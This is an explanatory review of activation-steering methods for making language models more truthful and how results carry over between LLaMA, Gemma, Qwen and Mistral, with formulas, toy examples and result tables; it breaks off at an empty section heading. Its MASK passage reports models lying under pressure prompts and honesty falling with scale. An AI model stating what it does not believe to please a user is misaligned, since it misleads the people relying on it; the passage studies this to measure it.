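# Do steering interventions that improve truthfulness generalise across model families such as LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral?

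## What steering for truthfulness is, and what could carry over between models

Activation steering changes a large language model's behaviour by altering the numbers inside it while it runs, without retraining. Researchers have used it to make models less toxic, more or less willing to refuse requests, and more truthful. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 130 papers and counted 17 experiments in which steering significantly improved truthfulness and one in which it failed. They warned that failed experiments are less likely to be published. Of the ten models that researchers had steered most often by August 2024, eight were Meta's LLaMA models or derivatives of them. Success in those models does not show whether steering would also work in Qwen, from the Chinese company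 Alibaba, or Mistral, from the French company Mistral AI.

### Activations and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer computes an update from the current list and adds it to the list. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Within a layer, the updates come from many parallel attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which processes each token on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into probabilities for the next token, outputs one token, and repeats the process.

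Every later layer works from the running total, so a change halfway up the stack affects everything after it. Steering makes such a change on purpose. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, describe it as adding a constant vector to the activation. With a dial for strength, the formula is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. Researchers often apply it at every token the model generates. The same formula is still the starting point in *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026). A close relative, the inference-time intervention of Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, pushes the outputs of selected attention heads instead of the whole residual stream.

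To get v, a researcher collects pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest. The pair might be one question with a true and a false answer, or one request with an instruction to be honest and then with an instruction to lie. The model processes both texts, and the researcher records the activations at one layer. There are three common ways to turn these recordings into a vector:

- The difference of means is the average activation on the honest texts minus the average on the dishonest ones.
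- The first principal component of the pairwise differences is the direction along which those differences vary most.
- The weights of a probe, a simple classifier that someone trains to tell honest activations from dishonest ones, also define a direction.

Here is a toy case with invented activations of only two numbers each (real ones have thousands).

| Request | Honest | Lying | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
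| 1 | (4, 2) | (0, 1) | (4, 1) |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (1, 1) | (4, 3) |
| 3 | (6, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, −1) |

The honest average is (5, 2) and the lying average is (1, 1), so the difference of means is v = (4, 1). Suppose a new activation is at (1, 1). With α = 1 it moves to (5, 2), the honest average. With α = 0.5 it moves halfway there, to (3, 1.5). With α = 3 it moves to (13, 4), far from any activation the toy model produced without steering. Overshooting also matters in practice. Wehner and colleagues report that stronger interventions do more damage to a model's general capabilities.

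The other two recipes give different vectors from the same six points. A probe can separate the groups perfectly by checking whether the first number exceeds 3, which gives the direction (1, 0). The differences all have 4 as their first number, so they vary only in the second, and the first principal component is (0, 1). This is 76 degrees from the difference of means, and adding it does almost nothing to move a lying activation towards the honest group. A principal component also has no sign, since (0, −1) fits the data equally well. Software such as *EasySteer* (2025) therefore flips the vector where necessary, so that the positive examples lie further along it than the negative ones.

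Im and Li proved that steering with the difference of means minimises the average squared distance between each steered negative activation and its positive partner. This method also did best in most of their tests, which covered seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA chat model. On multiple-choice questions about corrigibility (roughly, whether a model accepts correction), it reached 90% accuracy, against 82% for probe weights and 68% for the principal component of the differences. But the theorem covers where activations land rather than what the model then writes, and truthfulness was not one of the seven behaviours.

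None of these recipes specifies the layer or the strength, so researchers find both by trial, in a layer sweep. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tried 22 layers at five strengths, a total of 110 runs for one behaviour in one model. The best layer often differs between behaviours and between models, so a new model usually means a new sweep. To shorten the sweep, the paper measured how cleanly the training activations separate along v at each layer, then steered only at the three layers with the cleanest separation. In multiple-choice tests on a Gemma (Google's family), a LLaMA and a Qwen model, this recovered a median of 97% of the full sweep's gain with 15 runs instead of 110. A rule for finding a good layer can therefore work in several families even when the best layer differs between them.

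### Truthfulness against honesty

The steering literature often uses "truthful" and "honest" almost interchangeably, but *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, defines them differently. A system is truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can still state falsehoods.

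Here, a model's "belief" means the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that answer is consistent with its replies to related questions. This working definition comes from *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025).

When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered that you may develop arthritis, which is a popular misconception. If a model gives that answer however the question is phrased, the answer is false but honest. A second model might answer "nothing harmful" to a neutral question but say arthritis when instructed to play a salesman of finger braces, and its false answer would be dishonest. If the first model were told to play a salesman who profits when customers think cracking is harmless, it might tell them that it is safe. That answer would be true but dishonest, and a steering vector that made the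 model more honest would make its answer false.

### How TruthfulQA and MASK keep score

Most work on steering for truth uses *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories, including the knuckle question. It targets false answers that a model is likely to give because people often write them, which Lin and colleagues call imitative falsehoods. They wrote 437 of the questions by testing drafts on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right, then added 380 more without that filter.

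Two of the three usual ways to score TruthfulQA are MC1 and MC2. MC1 offers one true answer and several false ones, and the model gets the point if it assigns the true answer the highest probability. MC2 allows several true answers and measures their share of the total probability. The two scores can differ for the same question. If a model gives one false answer a probability of 0.04 and each of two true answers 0.03, it scores zero on MC1 and 0.06 / 0.10, or 60%, on MC2. Both are calculated without the model writing anything, so steering can raise them without changing any answer a user would see.

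The third way is to let the model answer freely and have a person or another model judge the result. Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false, so they also judge whether an answer is informative. Li and colleagues multiply the two rates. If 80% of a model's answers are truthful and 90% are informative, it scores 72%, and a model that always declines to comment scores zero. The automatic judge that Lin and colleagues trained matched human verdicts on truth 90–96% of the time for models whose answers were not in its training data.

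*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* describes a weakness in the benchmark's multiple-choice format. Many evaluators now show the model all the options at once, and because several false options can be paraphrases of each other, a model can beat chance by picking the odd one out. The benchmark's makers built a version with only one true and one false option. Nearly all models did better on it than on the old version, which suggests that they had not been relying on this strategy.

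MASK tests honesty instead. Each of its 1,500 examples starts from a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. It might, say, cast the model as a press officer who wants the figure to look low.
2. Separate neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times, with two further indirect questions where the proposition is a yes-or-no matter. These establish the belief.
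3. A judge model extracts the value that each reply commits to, and a program compares the statement with the belief.

A mismatch counts as a lie. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated pipeline on 86.4% of them. They also score accuracy separately, by comparing belief with fact. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). A bigger model may therefore score higher on TruthfulQA because it has more of the facts right, without being more honest.

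The MASK honesty score is one minus the share of lies. Evasive replies and cases where the model shows no consistent belief do not count as lies. A steering vector could therefore raise the score by making a model dodge questions or answer too inconsistently for any belief to be detected. A reported gain is stronger evidence of improved honesty if the share of plainly honest answers also rises.

### Families, lineages and kinds of training

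A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name. For steering, the history of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) probably matters more than its family name. Developers first pretrain a base model to predict text. They then adjust its weights by training it further on instructions and conversations, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind that people chat with. A base model and all the models fine-tuned from it form a lineage.

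A model's name is not a reliable guide to its lineage. Vicuna 1.5, a chat model from an academic team, is LLaMA 2 with further training, so the two belong to one lineage. (The earlier Vicuna that Li and colleagues steered came from the first LLaMA.) LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3 share a name, but Meta pretrained them separately. A result that holds in both LLaMA 2 and Vicuna 1.5 is therefore weaker evidence of generality than the two names suggest, and one that holds in both LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3 is somewhat stronger.

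Whether steering carries over from base models to instruction-tuned ones is a separate question from whether it carries over between families. In the survey by Wehner and colleagues, 164 of 229 experiments used models without preference training, although most models people talk to have had it. Two of the papers they reviewed found that steering had a larger effect on base models, and two others found no clear relationship. One reason to expect smaller truthfulness gains in tuned models is that tuning already improves truthfulness. TruthfulQA's makers report that base models score well below chat models of similar general ability.

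### Three claims inside "generalises"

If steering has made one LLaMA model more truthful, the claim that this result generalises to Qwen could mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that *refitting the method* works. A researcher repeats the whole procedure on the Qwen model, with new activations, a new vector and a new sweep for layer and strength, and truthfulness improves again. To test this, researchers need several models from separate lineages and separate questions for tuning and scoring, and they need to count the models that did not improve. The size of the gain can also differ between models. When Hundia and colleagues refitted one method to three families, the best setting raised steering accuracy on a set of hallucination questions from 32% to 96% in Gemma, from 36% to 80% in LLaMA and from 28% to 66% in Qwen. These figures are rough because each model had only 50 test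 questions, but the method plainly worked in all three and worked much better in Gemma.

*Reusing the settings* is a more demanding form of transfer, in which the researcher computes a new vector for Qwen but keeps the layer position and strength that worked best in LLaMA. This avoids a new sweep over layers and strengths. Because models differ in depth, layers have to be matched by their fraction of the way up, so layer 16 of 32 corresponds to layer 14 of 28. Strength is harder to match, because activations can be much larger in one model than in another, and an α that has a mild effect on the first model may severely degrade the second. Li and colleagues multiply α by the standard deviation of the activations along the steering direction, which removes some of this difference. In a fair test, the researcher fixes the settings on the first model before looking at the second, then compares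 the result with both the unsteered second model and the best result from the second model's own sweep. The second comparison shows how much improvement is lost by reusing the settings.

The strongest claim is that *reusing the vector* works, so that a direction computed in LLaMA makes Qwen more truthful. Researchers sometimes reuse a ranking of attention heads instead. Reuse is plausible within a lineage, since fine-tuning starts from the same weights. It is harder between separately pretrained models, because nothing in training makes the thousandth number of an activation mean the same thing in both. Their activations may also differ in size (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B), in which case the vector can't be added until it is converted to the second model's activation space. A test of reuse needs a random vector of the same magnitude as a control, to show that the direction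 matters and not just the disturbance, and the second model's own vector as a benchmark. Wehner and colleagues cite a case in which researchers applied steering findings from smaller models to larger ones, but the behaviour was toxicity, not truthfulness.

Researchers often use the phrase "model-agnostic" without distinguishing between these claims. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, use it for a method whose settings they chose by grid search on a quarter of MASK set aside for tuning, so their claim is about refitting. Li and colleagues likewise describe their idea as applicable to any GPT-style system whose internal activations are accessible. Anyone can run the procedure on such a system, but how much it will help remains open. In other papers, the phrase could also describe fixed settings or a vector that can be moved between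 models, and the quickest way to tell is to check what the researchers recomputed for each new model.

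## Inference-time intervention on TruthfulQA: LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen compared

Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention (ITI) in 2023, and other researchers have since refitted it to newer LLaMA models, Gemma and Qwen by repeating the whole procedure. ITI raised the TruthfulQA scores of most LLaMA models, helped Gemma in one comparison but not in another, and greatly lowered the scores of two Qwen models. Some newer methods have raised the score of every model their developers tried.

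### Steering a few dozen attention heads

Li and colleagues started from a mismatch in LLaMA-7B. A probe on the model's activations could often tell true answers from false ones, even though the model itself gave mostly false answers. They put the difference in accuracy at 40%. (The comparison is generous to the probe, which would be right half the time by guessing.) ITI tries to close this gap in five steps:

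1. The researcher joins each TruthfulQA question to each of its reference answers, which gives 5,918 pairs with a label of true or false. The model processes each pair, and the researcher records the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. The researcher trains a separate probe for each head on four-fifths of the pairs and tests it on the rest. Many of the probes in LLaMA-7B did no better than chance. The best, for the 18th head in the 14th layer, was right 83.3% of the time.
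3. The researcher ranks the heads by this validation accuracy and keeps the top K.
4. For each of these heads, the researcher computes a direction θ, of length 1, that points from false answers towards true ones. The standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ is σ.
5. While the model writes its answer, the software adds the same shift to the output of each chosen head at every token.

If x is a head's output and α the steering strength, the shifted output is

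x′ = x + ασθ

If α is 15, the output of a head with σ = 0.2 shifts by 3 along its direction, and the output of a head with σ = 0.02 shifts by 0.3, so a single α can work for heads whose outputs differ in scale.

A shift of 15 standard deviations is very large for any one head. LLaMA-7B seems to still work under it because ITI shifts only a few heads. Li and colleagues chose 48 of the model's 1,024 (K = 48). When they shifted every head instead, the best strength fell to 5. The product of the truthful and informative rates was 30.5% without steering, 35.4% with every head shifted, and 42.3% with head selection.

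The choice of direction θ also makes a large difference. Li and colleagues compared several directions in LLaMA-7B, each at its best strength. A random direction gave a combined score of 31.2%, the probe's weights gave 34.8%, and the difference of means, which they used in their other experiments, gave 42.3%. The random direction's result suggests that disturbing the model is not enough to make it more truthful.

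They had no theory for choosing the best K or α, so they tested a range of values for both on a tenth of the questions. As α grew, the combined score rose and then fell, and the model answered "I have no comment" more often. After this tuning, ITI adds almost no computation when the model runs, because the shift never changes and an engineer can build it into the model's bias terms (constants that each layer adds anyway).

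### The 2023 results came from a single lineage

Li and colleagues tested ITI on LLaMA-7B and on two instruction-tuned versions of it, Alpaca and Vicuna. They split the questions into two halves, found the directions on one half and scored the models on the other, then swapped the halves. The scores are percentages for the unsteered and steered models.

| Model | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Multiple choice (MC1) |
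|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 42.3 | 31.6 → 45.1 | 25.7 → 28.8 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

The paper's abstract describes its headline result, Alpaca's rise from 32.5% to 65.1%, as a gain in truthfulness, but those figures are the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness. The distinction hardly matters for Alpaca, since nearly all its answers were informative with or without steering. It does matter for Vicuna, whose truthful rate rose by 33 points while its informative rate, inferred from the two columns, fell from about 93% to 84%.

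Steering also made Vicuna worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its cross-entropy loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose from 2.63 to 3.36. This means the probability it gave the correct next token, averaged geometrically, fell by slightly more than half. Alpaca's loss rose only half as much.

Li and colleagues gave several methods the same 5% of TruthfulQA, about 40 questions, to learn from. ITI raised LLaMA-7B's combined score from 30.5% to 43.5%, but putting the example questions and answers in the prompt raised it to 49.5%. Adding ITI to that prompt raised the score by about two more points, to 51.4%.

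Li and colleagues tested whether the effect was specific to TruthfulQA by applying the same directions and settings to three other benchmarks. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. On both, the model only had to assign a higher probability to the true answer than to a plausible false one written by GPT-4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2%. These gains are modest, but they make it less likely that ITI works only because of quirks in TruthfulQA.

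The instruction-tuned models gained more than the base model on every measure in the table. All three models derive from the same pretrained weights, so these results show how the effect differs between base and instruction-tuned models, but not whether it generalises to other families.

### Seven newer models from three families

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, refitted ITI and several competing methods to two LLaMA, two Gemma and three Qwen models. Each model gave free-form answers to the TruthfulQA questions, and two fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B models scored the answers for truth and informativeness. The table gives the combined score as a percentage, with MMLU accuracy (also a percentage) in brackets as a check on general ability.

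| Model | Unsteered | ITI | ActAdd | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.2 (29.6) | 45.8 (34.3) | 33.3 (25.3) | 58.0 (29.8) |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 (64.7) | 53.2 (67.2) | 59.1 (46.6) | 63.6 (65.0) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 (51.9) | 47.5 (54.0) | 59.0 (35.3) | 67.8 (48.8) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.5 (71.7) | 40.1 (72.7) | 49.1 (57.0) | 63.8 (70.1) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 41.6 (67.8) | 43.9 (67.8) | 48.6 (49.2) | 60.6 (65.4) |
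| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 (78.8) | 57.0 (79.0) | 55.9 (61.0) | 76.3 (71.7) |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3 (82.8) | 53.2 (83.0) | not tested | 84.7 (75.4) |

ITI's gains here are much smaller than those in Alpaca. The two LLaMA models improved by six and seven points. Neither Gemma model improved, and Qwen scores rose in some cases and fell in others. With 817 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of questions alone, so the changes of one or two points are probably noise. ITI therefore had a real effect in LLaMA and probably one in Qwen-2.5-14B, but there is no sign of an effect in Gemma.

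The three small losses are odd because Skifstad and colleagues report that they tuned every method, including the competing ones, for its main score. A search that included very weak steering should have found a setting at least as good as no steering. Either the search was coarse or the tuning aimed at something other than the main score, and in both cases ITI might have done somewhat better in Gemma with more careful tuning.

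Activation addition (ActAdd) is the simplest form of steering, and its vector originally came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. It beat ITI on the combined score in four of the six models on which Skifstad and colleagues tested both, including Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but it lowered MMLU accuracy by more than most people would accept. Accuracy fell by 15 to 19 points in the five larger models, and in Llama-3.2-1B it fell to 25.3%, about what guessing among four options would give. In Qwen-2.5-14B, ActAdd lowered MMLU accuracy by 18 points without beating ITI on the combined score.

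A-LQR is the new method that Skifstad and colleagues propose. ITI and ActAdd push equally hard whatever the model is doing, whereas A-LQR first measures how far the current activation z lies along the steering direction v and then corrects for the shortfall from a target β*. Its push at each layer is

u = (β* − v·z)Kv

If the target is 10 and the activation is at 4, the push is proportional to 6. If the activation is already at 9, the push is proportional to 1. K is a matrix that the researchers compute in advance with the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering. They approximate each layer by a linear map, work out how a push at one layer will affect the later ones, and choose K to come close to the targets with little total disturbance. (This K has nothing to do with the number of heads in ITI.)

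A-LQR raised the combined score in all seven models, by 17 to 29 points. A simpler controller with the same targets raised it by 8 to 23 points in all seven, and ODESteer, another recent method, raised it by 11 to 18 points in the six models where Skifstad and colleagues tried it. Refitting these methods worked in all three families, so ITI's failure in Gemma does not mean that Gemma is hard to steer towards truthfulness.

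There are two reasons to discount the size of these gains. First, A-LQR lowered MMLU scores by about seven points on both of the larger Qwen models, and by about three points at most on the other models. Second, Skifstad and colleagues built their vectors from TruthfulQA's own true and false answers, then scored the models on TruthfulQA, and they don't mention holding out any questions. Although one direction per layer can hardly store the answers to 817 questions, it could capture what the benchmark's true answers have in common, such as a debunking tone, and the judges may give answers with that tone higher scores.

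### ITI's failure in Qwen, and a better choice of heads

In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used separate questions for training (326), validation (82) and final scoring (409). They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models, and found that ITI seriously harmed Qwen's performance. The scores are MC1, in per cent.

| Model | Type | Unsteered | ITI | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
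| LLaMA-7B | base | 25.5 | 27.4 | 34.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | base | 26.9 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | tuned | 28.5 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | tuned | 35.4 | 35.0 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | tuned | 38.6 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | base | 39.5 | 30.7 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | tuned | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 |

REAL chooses heads differently from ITI. For each head, it trains a small network that compresses the head's output into a short string of codes, then scores the head by how well those codes separate true answers from false ones. Unlike ITI's probe, this network can detect patterns that no single direction captures. The version in the table steers the top 48 heads with the same kind of difference-of-means vector as ITI, but steers higher-scoring heads more strongly.

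With this change, the score rose in all seven models, by 3 to 12 points. Zhan and colleagues advertise an improvement of up to 81.5%, but that is the relative gain over the failed ITI run in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 24.5% to 44.4%. The relative gain over the unmodified model is about 10%, on held-out questions in a family where ITI had lowered scores.

Zhan and colleagues suspect that ITI failed in Qwen and Llama 3.1 because these models use grouped-query attention, where several heads share the key and value weights they use to read information from other tokens. In the older LLaMA models, each head has its own. Zhan and colleagues' own results only partly fit this explanation, because ITI also failed to help Llama-2-13B-Chat, which has the older design. DoLa, which compares the predictions of different layers instead of steering, didn't help that model either. Contrary to the explanation,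 Skifstad and colleagues found that ITI helped Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B, which both use grouped-query attention.

Poor head selection seems a better explanation. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ITI's top 48 heads and REAL's top 48 barely overlapped. With the same type of vector, steering REAL's heads helped, while steering ITI's heads did damage.

Excessive steering strength may also have contributed. Zhan and colleagues varied the strength in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that ITI's MC1 score peaked at 35.2% at a strength of 10, then fell to 26.1% at 20, which is worse than no steering. The useful range is narrow, and a setting just past the peak in one model could be far past it in another. Li and colleagues originally chose the 48 heads for LLaMA-7B. If the strength in the Qwen runs also came from LLaMA, part of the failure comes from reusing the settings, not from refitting the method.

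Two pairs in the table differ only in instruction tuning, and in both the base model gained more. REAL raised Llama-2-7B's score by 12.4 points and its chat version's by 8.5, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's by 6.1 points and its instruct version's by 4.2. Li and colleagues found the opposite in 2023, when the instruction-tuned Alpaca and Vicuna gained more than LLaMA-7B. However, Alpaca started barely above its base model, so it had plenty of room to improve. The four newer models are too few to establish a rule, but REAL improved all of them.

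LoFiT had the highest scores but was tested on the narrowest set of models. The method, which learns its steering vectors by training on preferred and rejected answers, took Llama-2-7B from 26.9% to 58.1% and did about as well in LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Zhan and colleagues could not run it on Llama 3 or Qwen because its official code did not support them, so the highest scores cover only the two oldest generations of LLaMA.

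### Strengths and layers that carry over, and some that do not

All the comparisons so far involve refitting, and much of that work is searching for an intervention strength. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) tried to eliminate this search in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*. Their method, activation transport, treats each number in an activation separately and fits a straight line that maps the number's values on false answers to its values on true answers.

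For example, one of these numbers might average 2 on false answers, with a standard deviation of 1, and 5 on true answers, with a standard deviation of 2. Ordinary steering adds the difference of 3 to every value, so a 3 becomes a 6. Activation transport also stretches the spread, so a 3, which is one standard deviation above the old average, becomes a 7, which is one standard deviation above the new average. The strength λ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full move), so it has a natural maximum that means the same thing in every model.

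Rodríguez and colleagues tested this on Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B. The MC1 score rose from 21.1% to 26.0% in Gemma and from 25.5% to 33.2% in LLaMA, while MMLU accuracy fell by 1.6 and 0.6 points respectively. In both models, the best results came from intervening on the layer normalisations (steps that rescale activations before or after a layer's main computations) with λ = 1. This is some evidence that the settings can be reused across models, though it comes from only two.

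ActAdd's best strength was 3.0 in Gemma and 0.7 in LLaMA. ITI looked more portable on TruthfulQA, where its best strength was 2 in both, but for reducing toxicity its best strengths were 8 in Gemma and 3 in LLaMA.

In the same experiments, ITI raised Gemma2-2B's MC1 score by 3.5 points and its MC2 score by 4.3, whereas Skifstad and colleagues had found no benefit in that model. Unlike them, Rodríguez and colleagues took the direction from the probe's weights, steered the multilayer perceptrons instead of selected attention heads, and scored multiple-choice instead of written answers. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, so it is too strong to conclude that ITI does not work in Gemma.

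ActAdd's results also differ between the two studies. Rodríguez and colleagues picked steering strengths that kept the loss on MMLU small, and ActAdd gained only 2.0 points on TruthfulQA in Gemma and 0.7 in LLaMA. Skifstad and colleagues ended up with much stronger steering, which produced larger gains but made MMLU scores collapse. A figure for ActAdd's effect on Llama-3-8B would therefore mean little without the steering strength used.

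*End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group at Apple, shows the limits of a shared setting. It introduced LinEAS, which fits the same kind of linear maps for all layers together, so that each map accounts for the others. The paper compared LinEAS with the earlier activation transport, training both on only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. These experiments measured toxicity, not truthfulness, so they are indirect evidence.

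When applied at the layer normalisations, the earlier method cut the share of toxic replies on one test from 13.4% to 7.3% in Gemma2-2B, but raised it from 23.1% to 25.5% in Qwen-1.5B and from 18.6% to 24.3% in DeepSeek-7B. LinEAS reduced the share to about 12% in both Qwen-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B.

The small sample cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers applied the earlier method to the outputs of the attention blocks, still using 32 sentences of each kind, it reduced toxicity to 13.9% in Qwen and 11.1% in DeepSeek. Layer normalisations had seemed the best place to intervene in Gemma and LLaMA, but they worked badly in Qwen and DeepSeek. LinEAS was less sensitive to where it was applied, which would be useful to anyone who wants to avoid searching for the best place in each new model.

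### Why the gains look smaller than in 2023

The higher starting scores of newer models could explain ITI's results in only one of the two large comparisons. In the table from Zhan and colleagues, ITI helped the three models whose MC1 scores began below 29% and failed to help the four that began above 35%. In the other comparison, Gemma-2-9B started lower than most and gained nothing from ITI, while Qwen-2.5-14B started high and gained four points. A-LQR's largest gain was in Qwen-2.5-32B, which had the highest starting score of all, so that model clearly had room to improve even though ITI did not improve it.

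ITI also adds less when a better prompt has already raised the baseline. LLaMA-7B gained 13 points from ITI with a plain prompt, but two points with examples in the prompt. Instruction tuning probably teaches models much the same thing as those examples, so the gains in chat models are hard to compare across generations, since developers now put far more work into tuning than the makers of Alpaca did.

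The judge has changed as well. Li and colleagues used two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 as judges. When they compared the judges' scores with human ratings, they found that the judges slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness. OpenAI has since retired the underlying models, so nobody can repeat the 2023 scoring exactly.

Zhan and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini as the judge, with their own prompt, and it was very strict about informativeness. It rated 5% of the unsteered answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat as informative, and 23% of those from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The LLaMA-based judges used by Skifstad and colleagues rated over 94% of answers as informative for every unsteered model in their study. The models and prompts differ between the studies, but hardly by enough to explain the gap, so combined scores from different judges cannot be compared.

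Scores from the same judge can still be compared, and the main findings on Qwen held when gpt-5-mini was the judge. ITI lowered the truthful rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 57%, while REAL raised it to 81%. The damage from ITI was therefore not an artefact of the multiple-choice format.

As scored by the same judge, ITI raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's truthful rate from 33% to 55%, a much larger gain than the four points on MC1.

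The choice of metric can even decide whether a method seems to work at all:

- In Llama-3.2-1B, ActAdd raised the truthful rate from 42% to 62%. But the informative rate fell from 95% to 54%, so the combined score went down.
- In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ITI lowered MC1 from 38.6% to 36.7% and raised MC2 from 57.1% to 58.6%.
- In LLaMA-7B, with 5% of the questions to learn from, ITI raised the combined score by 13 points and MC1 by 0.2.

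The last case shows that the multiple-choice score may be a poor guide to written answers. MC1 rises only when a true answer overtakes all the false ones on the list. A model writing freely can also avoid a falsehood by giving an answer that isn't on the list, such as "I have no comment". The combined score is closer to what a user would experience, as long as the judge is reliable.

### The benchmark's own weaknesses

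TruthfulQA covers a small part of what people mean by truth. Li and colleagues stress this. They chose it to study how models avoid common human misconceptions, and they call for tests on a wider variety of benchmarks. Most of its questions invite a popular but false answer, so a model can do well by rejecting more claims. A steering vector that made a model more likely to reject any surprising claim might raise its score on questions about myths but lower its accuracy on surprising facts, and TruthfulQA would mostly measure the first effect.

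Steering makes this problem worse, because the researchers in the ITI, REAL and A-LQR experiments derived the vectors from the same benchmark they used for scoring. Li and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues tested on held-out questions, which rules out that the vector reflects particular answers, but it could still reflect the style of the people who wrote the answers. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them. That would raise the unsteered scores and leave less room for steering to improve them, without making the models more truthful elsewhere.

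Skifstad and colleagues include MMLU, the usual safeguard. It can expose a method that severely degrades a model, as it did with ActAdd. It is less useful for detecting a narrow kind of truthfulness, because exam questions seldom elicit myths.

Better evidence comes from applying what a method learned on TruthfulQA to other questions, as Li and colleagues did with LLaMA-7B. Zhan and colleagues similarly reused the heads that REAL had selected, without further tuning, on MQuAKE and CLUTRR, two sets of questions that test knowledge and reasoning. They got more exact answers than with no steering or with ITI. None of the researchers compared here steered a Mistral model for truthfulness, so these methods have no TruthfulQA results for that family.

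## A re-test of steering methods on up to 36 models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) took three methods that other researchers had each developed on a few models and tested them on up to 36 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models belong to nine families by name, but the paper counts 14 because it treats most generations (LLaMA 1, LLaMA 2 and so on) as separate families. Only one of the methods, DoLa, is designed to improve truthfulness, and they tested it on ten models. It raised TruthfulQA scores for LLaMA-7B and one other model, did not improve Mistral's and lowered those of both Qwen models.

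### How DoLa works

DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, adds no vector and leaves every activation as it is. It changes only decoding, the step that turns activations into a choice of next token. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, built it on the idea that facts emerge late in a model's stack of layers. In their example, the wrong answer "Seattle" (for the capital of Washington State) has a high probability at every layer, while the right answer, "Olympia", becomes likely only in the higher layers. DoLa favours tokens whose probability has grown:

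1. At each token, the software takes the activations at several earlier layers and converts them into next-token probabilities, with the same conversion that the model normally applies after its last layer. Researchers call this the logit lens.
2. It picks the early layer whose probabilities differ most from those of the last layer.
3. It gives each token the score F = log(q_last / q_early), where q_last and q_early are the token's probabilities at the two layers.
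4. It discards tokens whose last-layer probability falls below a cut-off, originally a tenth of the top token's probability. Without a cut-off, a nonsense token that rose from one in a billion to one in a million would get a huge score.
5. A function called softmax turns the remaining scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.5 at both layers and "Olympia" rises from 0.05 to 0.3 (these numbers are invented). The ratio is 1 for "Seattle" and 6 for "Olympia". If these were the only two candidates, DoLa would give "Olympia" a probability of 6/7, or 86%. The researcher has to choose the cut-off and the range of early layers to consider, and can refit both to each model.

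Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on the original LLaMA in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. In written answers to TruthfulQA, the combined score for truth and informativeness rose by 12 to 17 points at every size. Some of this gain came from fewer refusals to answer. LLaMA-33B's truthful rate fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, but its informative rate rose from 69.0% to 92.4%. On multiple choice, LLaMA-7B's MC1 score rose from 25.6% to 32.2% and its MC2 score from 40.6% to 63.8%. MC2 also rose steeply in the three larger sizes, but MC1 changed by little more than a point. Outside LLaMA, they report an improvement in MosaicML's MPT-7B and none in a small GPT-2.

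### Gains in two models out of ten

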